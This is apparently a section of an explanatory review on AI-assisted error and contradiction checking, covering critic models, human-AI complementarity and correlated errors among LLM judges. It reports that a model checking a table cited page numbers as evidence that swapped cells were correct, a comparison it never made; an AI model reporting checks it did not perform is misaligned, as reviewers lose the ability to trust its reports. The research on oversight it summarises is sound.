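Asking a model to check a text as a separate task helps with the last step, reporting the contradiction. The models in the tax study calculated an answer from contradictory facts but flagged most of the same contradictions when checking was their only task. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) found a similar gap with flawed premises. OpenAI's o4-mini pointed out 4.0% of them unprompted and 74.2% when told to check for errors. These figures measure only recall, so they don't show how many sound premises the model would have wrongly flagged.

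The evidence is mixed on whether the checker should work without seeing the earlier work. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system in which models write and criticise mathematical proofs. On one problem, a critic that had followed the earlier rounds accepted incomplete solutions seven times, while a fresh critic rejected all of them. But critics in the same system accepted a wrong proof of another problem and kept rejecting a solution that human referees considered correct apart from minor revisions.

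In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) ran a larger test with 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and then planted five errors in each, including one internal inconsistency. When the same model reviewed its work, its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original session, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling the model to review its work again in the original session was a poor check, with an F1 of 21.7%, significantly below the fresh session.

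A separate pass can also fail if the task is still too broad. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check a table that a person had extracted from ten documents. They had altered dates, swapped columns and rows, and inserted random sentences. The model detected 2 of the 39 deliberate errors. The swaps had put the wrong content in 40 cells, but the model missed every swap and cited page numbers as evidence that those cells were correct.

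These were external errors, since the table conflicted with the documents. The study also used one model, which is now old, and gave it five documents at a time. But the page numbers are a reason to be cautious when any checker reports "no problems found", because a citation can look like evidence of a comparison that the model never made.

A checker is safer if it has to quote both statements word for word, as Li and colleagues' program does, and ordinary code then confirms that both quotations appear in the text. The code catches invented quotations, but not real ones that concern different things. A reviewer can also read two quoted sentences much faster than two cited pages.

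### Critic models and human reviewers

OpenAI began training models to criticise text for human reviewers before ChatGPT existed. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to criticise summaries with or without a model's comments. Those who saw the comments found about 50% more flaws. People had deliberately written some of the summaries to mislead, and assisted reviewers found the intended flaw in these 50% more often.

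*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to computer code. Contractors hid bugs in programs written by ChatGPT, and other contractors and a model called CriticGPT reviewed the programs. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs, although the human reviewers spent a median of 50 minutes on each program. It also reported many more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, the resulting reviews were about as complete as the model's own, and they contained fewer false problems than the model's reviews but more than those written by people alone.

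Both studies used models that are now far out of date, and most of the errors were not contradictions. The critics' successors are in everyday use. Trębacz (2025) reported in a talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, that a model reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code and that more than 80% of developers' reactions are positive. OpenAI explains on its alignment blog that it accepted modestly lower recall to get fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy tool. The positive reactions are evidence that developers find the flags useful, but they don't show how many bugs the model misses.

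CLAIRE, a tool built by Semnani and colleagues, searches Wikipedia for statements that conflict with one on the page and shows the evidence to an editor. In a test, eight experienced editors spent 30 minutes checking one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes checking another without it, when they could use search engines and chatbots instead. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE. This is encouraging, though the sample was small and the researchers had picked articles they knew contained several inconsistencies.

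With ordinary articles, editors would see more false alarms. When the researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts, it flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of these as real inconsistencies. The other 21 flags, almost half, were wrong, so an editor who accepted every flag would have made 21 needless changes.

How a tool presents its findings affects whether people accept its mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate. The study focused on sentences for which an AI checker had low confidence. Some people saw only the search results and quotations that the checker had found. They were right more often than people with no help when the checker's verdict was correct (79.3% against 71.3%), and no less often when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). People who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict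 did even better when the verdict was correct, but significantly worse than people with no help when it was wrong.

One method used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and otherwise took a majority vote of people who were shown the quotations. It was 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But in a later round, when the people had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than having no help.

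*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with newer models. The study used 416 raters and eight sets of questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Where Claude Sonnet was wrong, the majority answer of three unaided raters was right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% when the raters saw Claude's three best answers in random order. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because raters who saw Claude's answers did better where Claude was right. The researchers caution that they did not design the comparison to establish cause and effect.

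None of these experiments concerned contradictions within a text. If the results carry over, a tool should show the reviewer the two passages that may conflict, without stating whether they do. Reviewers may also do better if they read the text and mark problems before seeing the tool's flags, so that they don't stop checking the passages it didn't flag.

### When reviewers miss the same contradictions

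Combining a person with a program seems likely to raise recall. For example, a reader might find 17% of the contradictions in a story, as the better of Li and colleagues' two writers did, and a program might find 55%. The reader then misses 83% and the program misses 45%. If their misses are independent, both miss the same 37% (0.83 × 0.45), so together they find about 63%.

The reader and the checker together will find fewer contradictions if the same ones are hard for both. Suppose half the contradictions are obvious and half are subtle. The reader finds 30% of the obvious ones and 4% of the subtle ones, and the checker finds 90% and 20%. Their averages are still 17% and 55%. Together they find 93% of the obvious ones but only 23% of the subtle ones, or 58% overall. In the worst case, the checker also finds everything the reader finds, and the total stays at 55%.

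Adding the reader also adds false alarms. In Li and colleagues' test, the average writer found 138.5 of the 1,000 planted errors and raised 71.5 false alarms. If the writer and the checker missed errors independently, the checker would have missed about 62 of the writer's finds. Each new find would come with roughly one extra false alarm, unless the checker had also raised those alarms.

Li and colleagues don't report how much the writers' findings overlapped with the program's, but other studies have measured shared errors. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models, and 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini. A person is therefore a more independent check on a model than another model is, though far from fully independent. In Shi and colleagues' tasks, the unaided raters, Claude or both were right on 78.0% of the questions. If their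 errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 87%.

Even 78.0% was not achievable in practice, because it requires knowing which source is right when the two disagree. The researchers tried many rules based on confidence, but on average these did slightly worse than the better source alone. Contradictions are easier in this respect, because a reviewer can settle every flag from either source by checking the text.

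Song's experiment shows the overlap between models more directly. One fresh review by Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of the 150 planted errors, and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. If the two reviews had been statistically independent, they would have found about 96 errors between them, but they found 85. A second fresh review by Claude found only eight errors that the first had missed.

Adding a GPT-5.4 review to a Claude review may have helped because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, rather than because it was a different model. GPT-5.4 alone found as many errors as the two Claude reviews together. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found almost as many as one review by each model (76 against 82 of 145 errors), and the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 found 53% of internal inconsistencies per review when it also saw the original request, and Claude found 37% without seeing it.

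Agreement among many models can be just as misleading. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten LLM judges choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. They estimated how many independent judges would carry the same amount of information:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.206, the effective number of judges is about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their effective number was only 1.4. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been with independent errors.

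Language models generally seem to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable or accurate models make more similar mistakes. Using a different kind of judge doesn't always help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with cheaper "decision models" and found that the two tended to err on the same items, so passing cases from one to the other helped little.

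Hossain and colleagues got more independent information by mixing leading models with small open ones, which raised the effective number to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. Adding a weak reviewer may therefore not be worthwhile, even if it misses different things than the others do.

Adding a program that only does arithmetic can catch a wrong total that both a reader and a language model accept, because the program's calculation doesn't depend on how plausible the sentence sounds. But if the program relies on the same model to extract the figures, it will also miss what the model overlooks.
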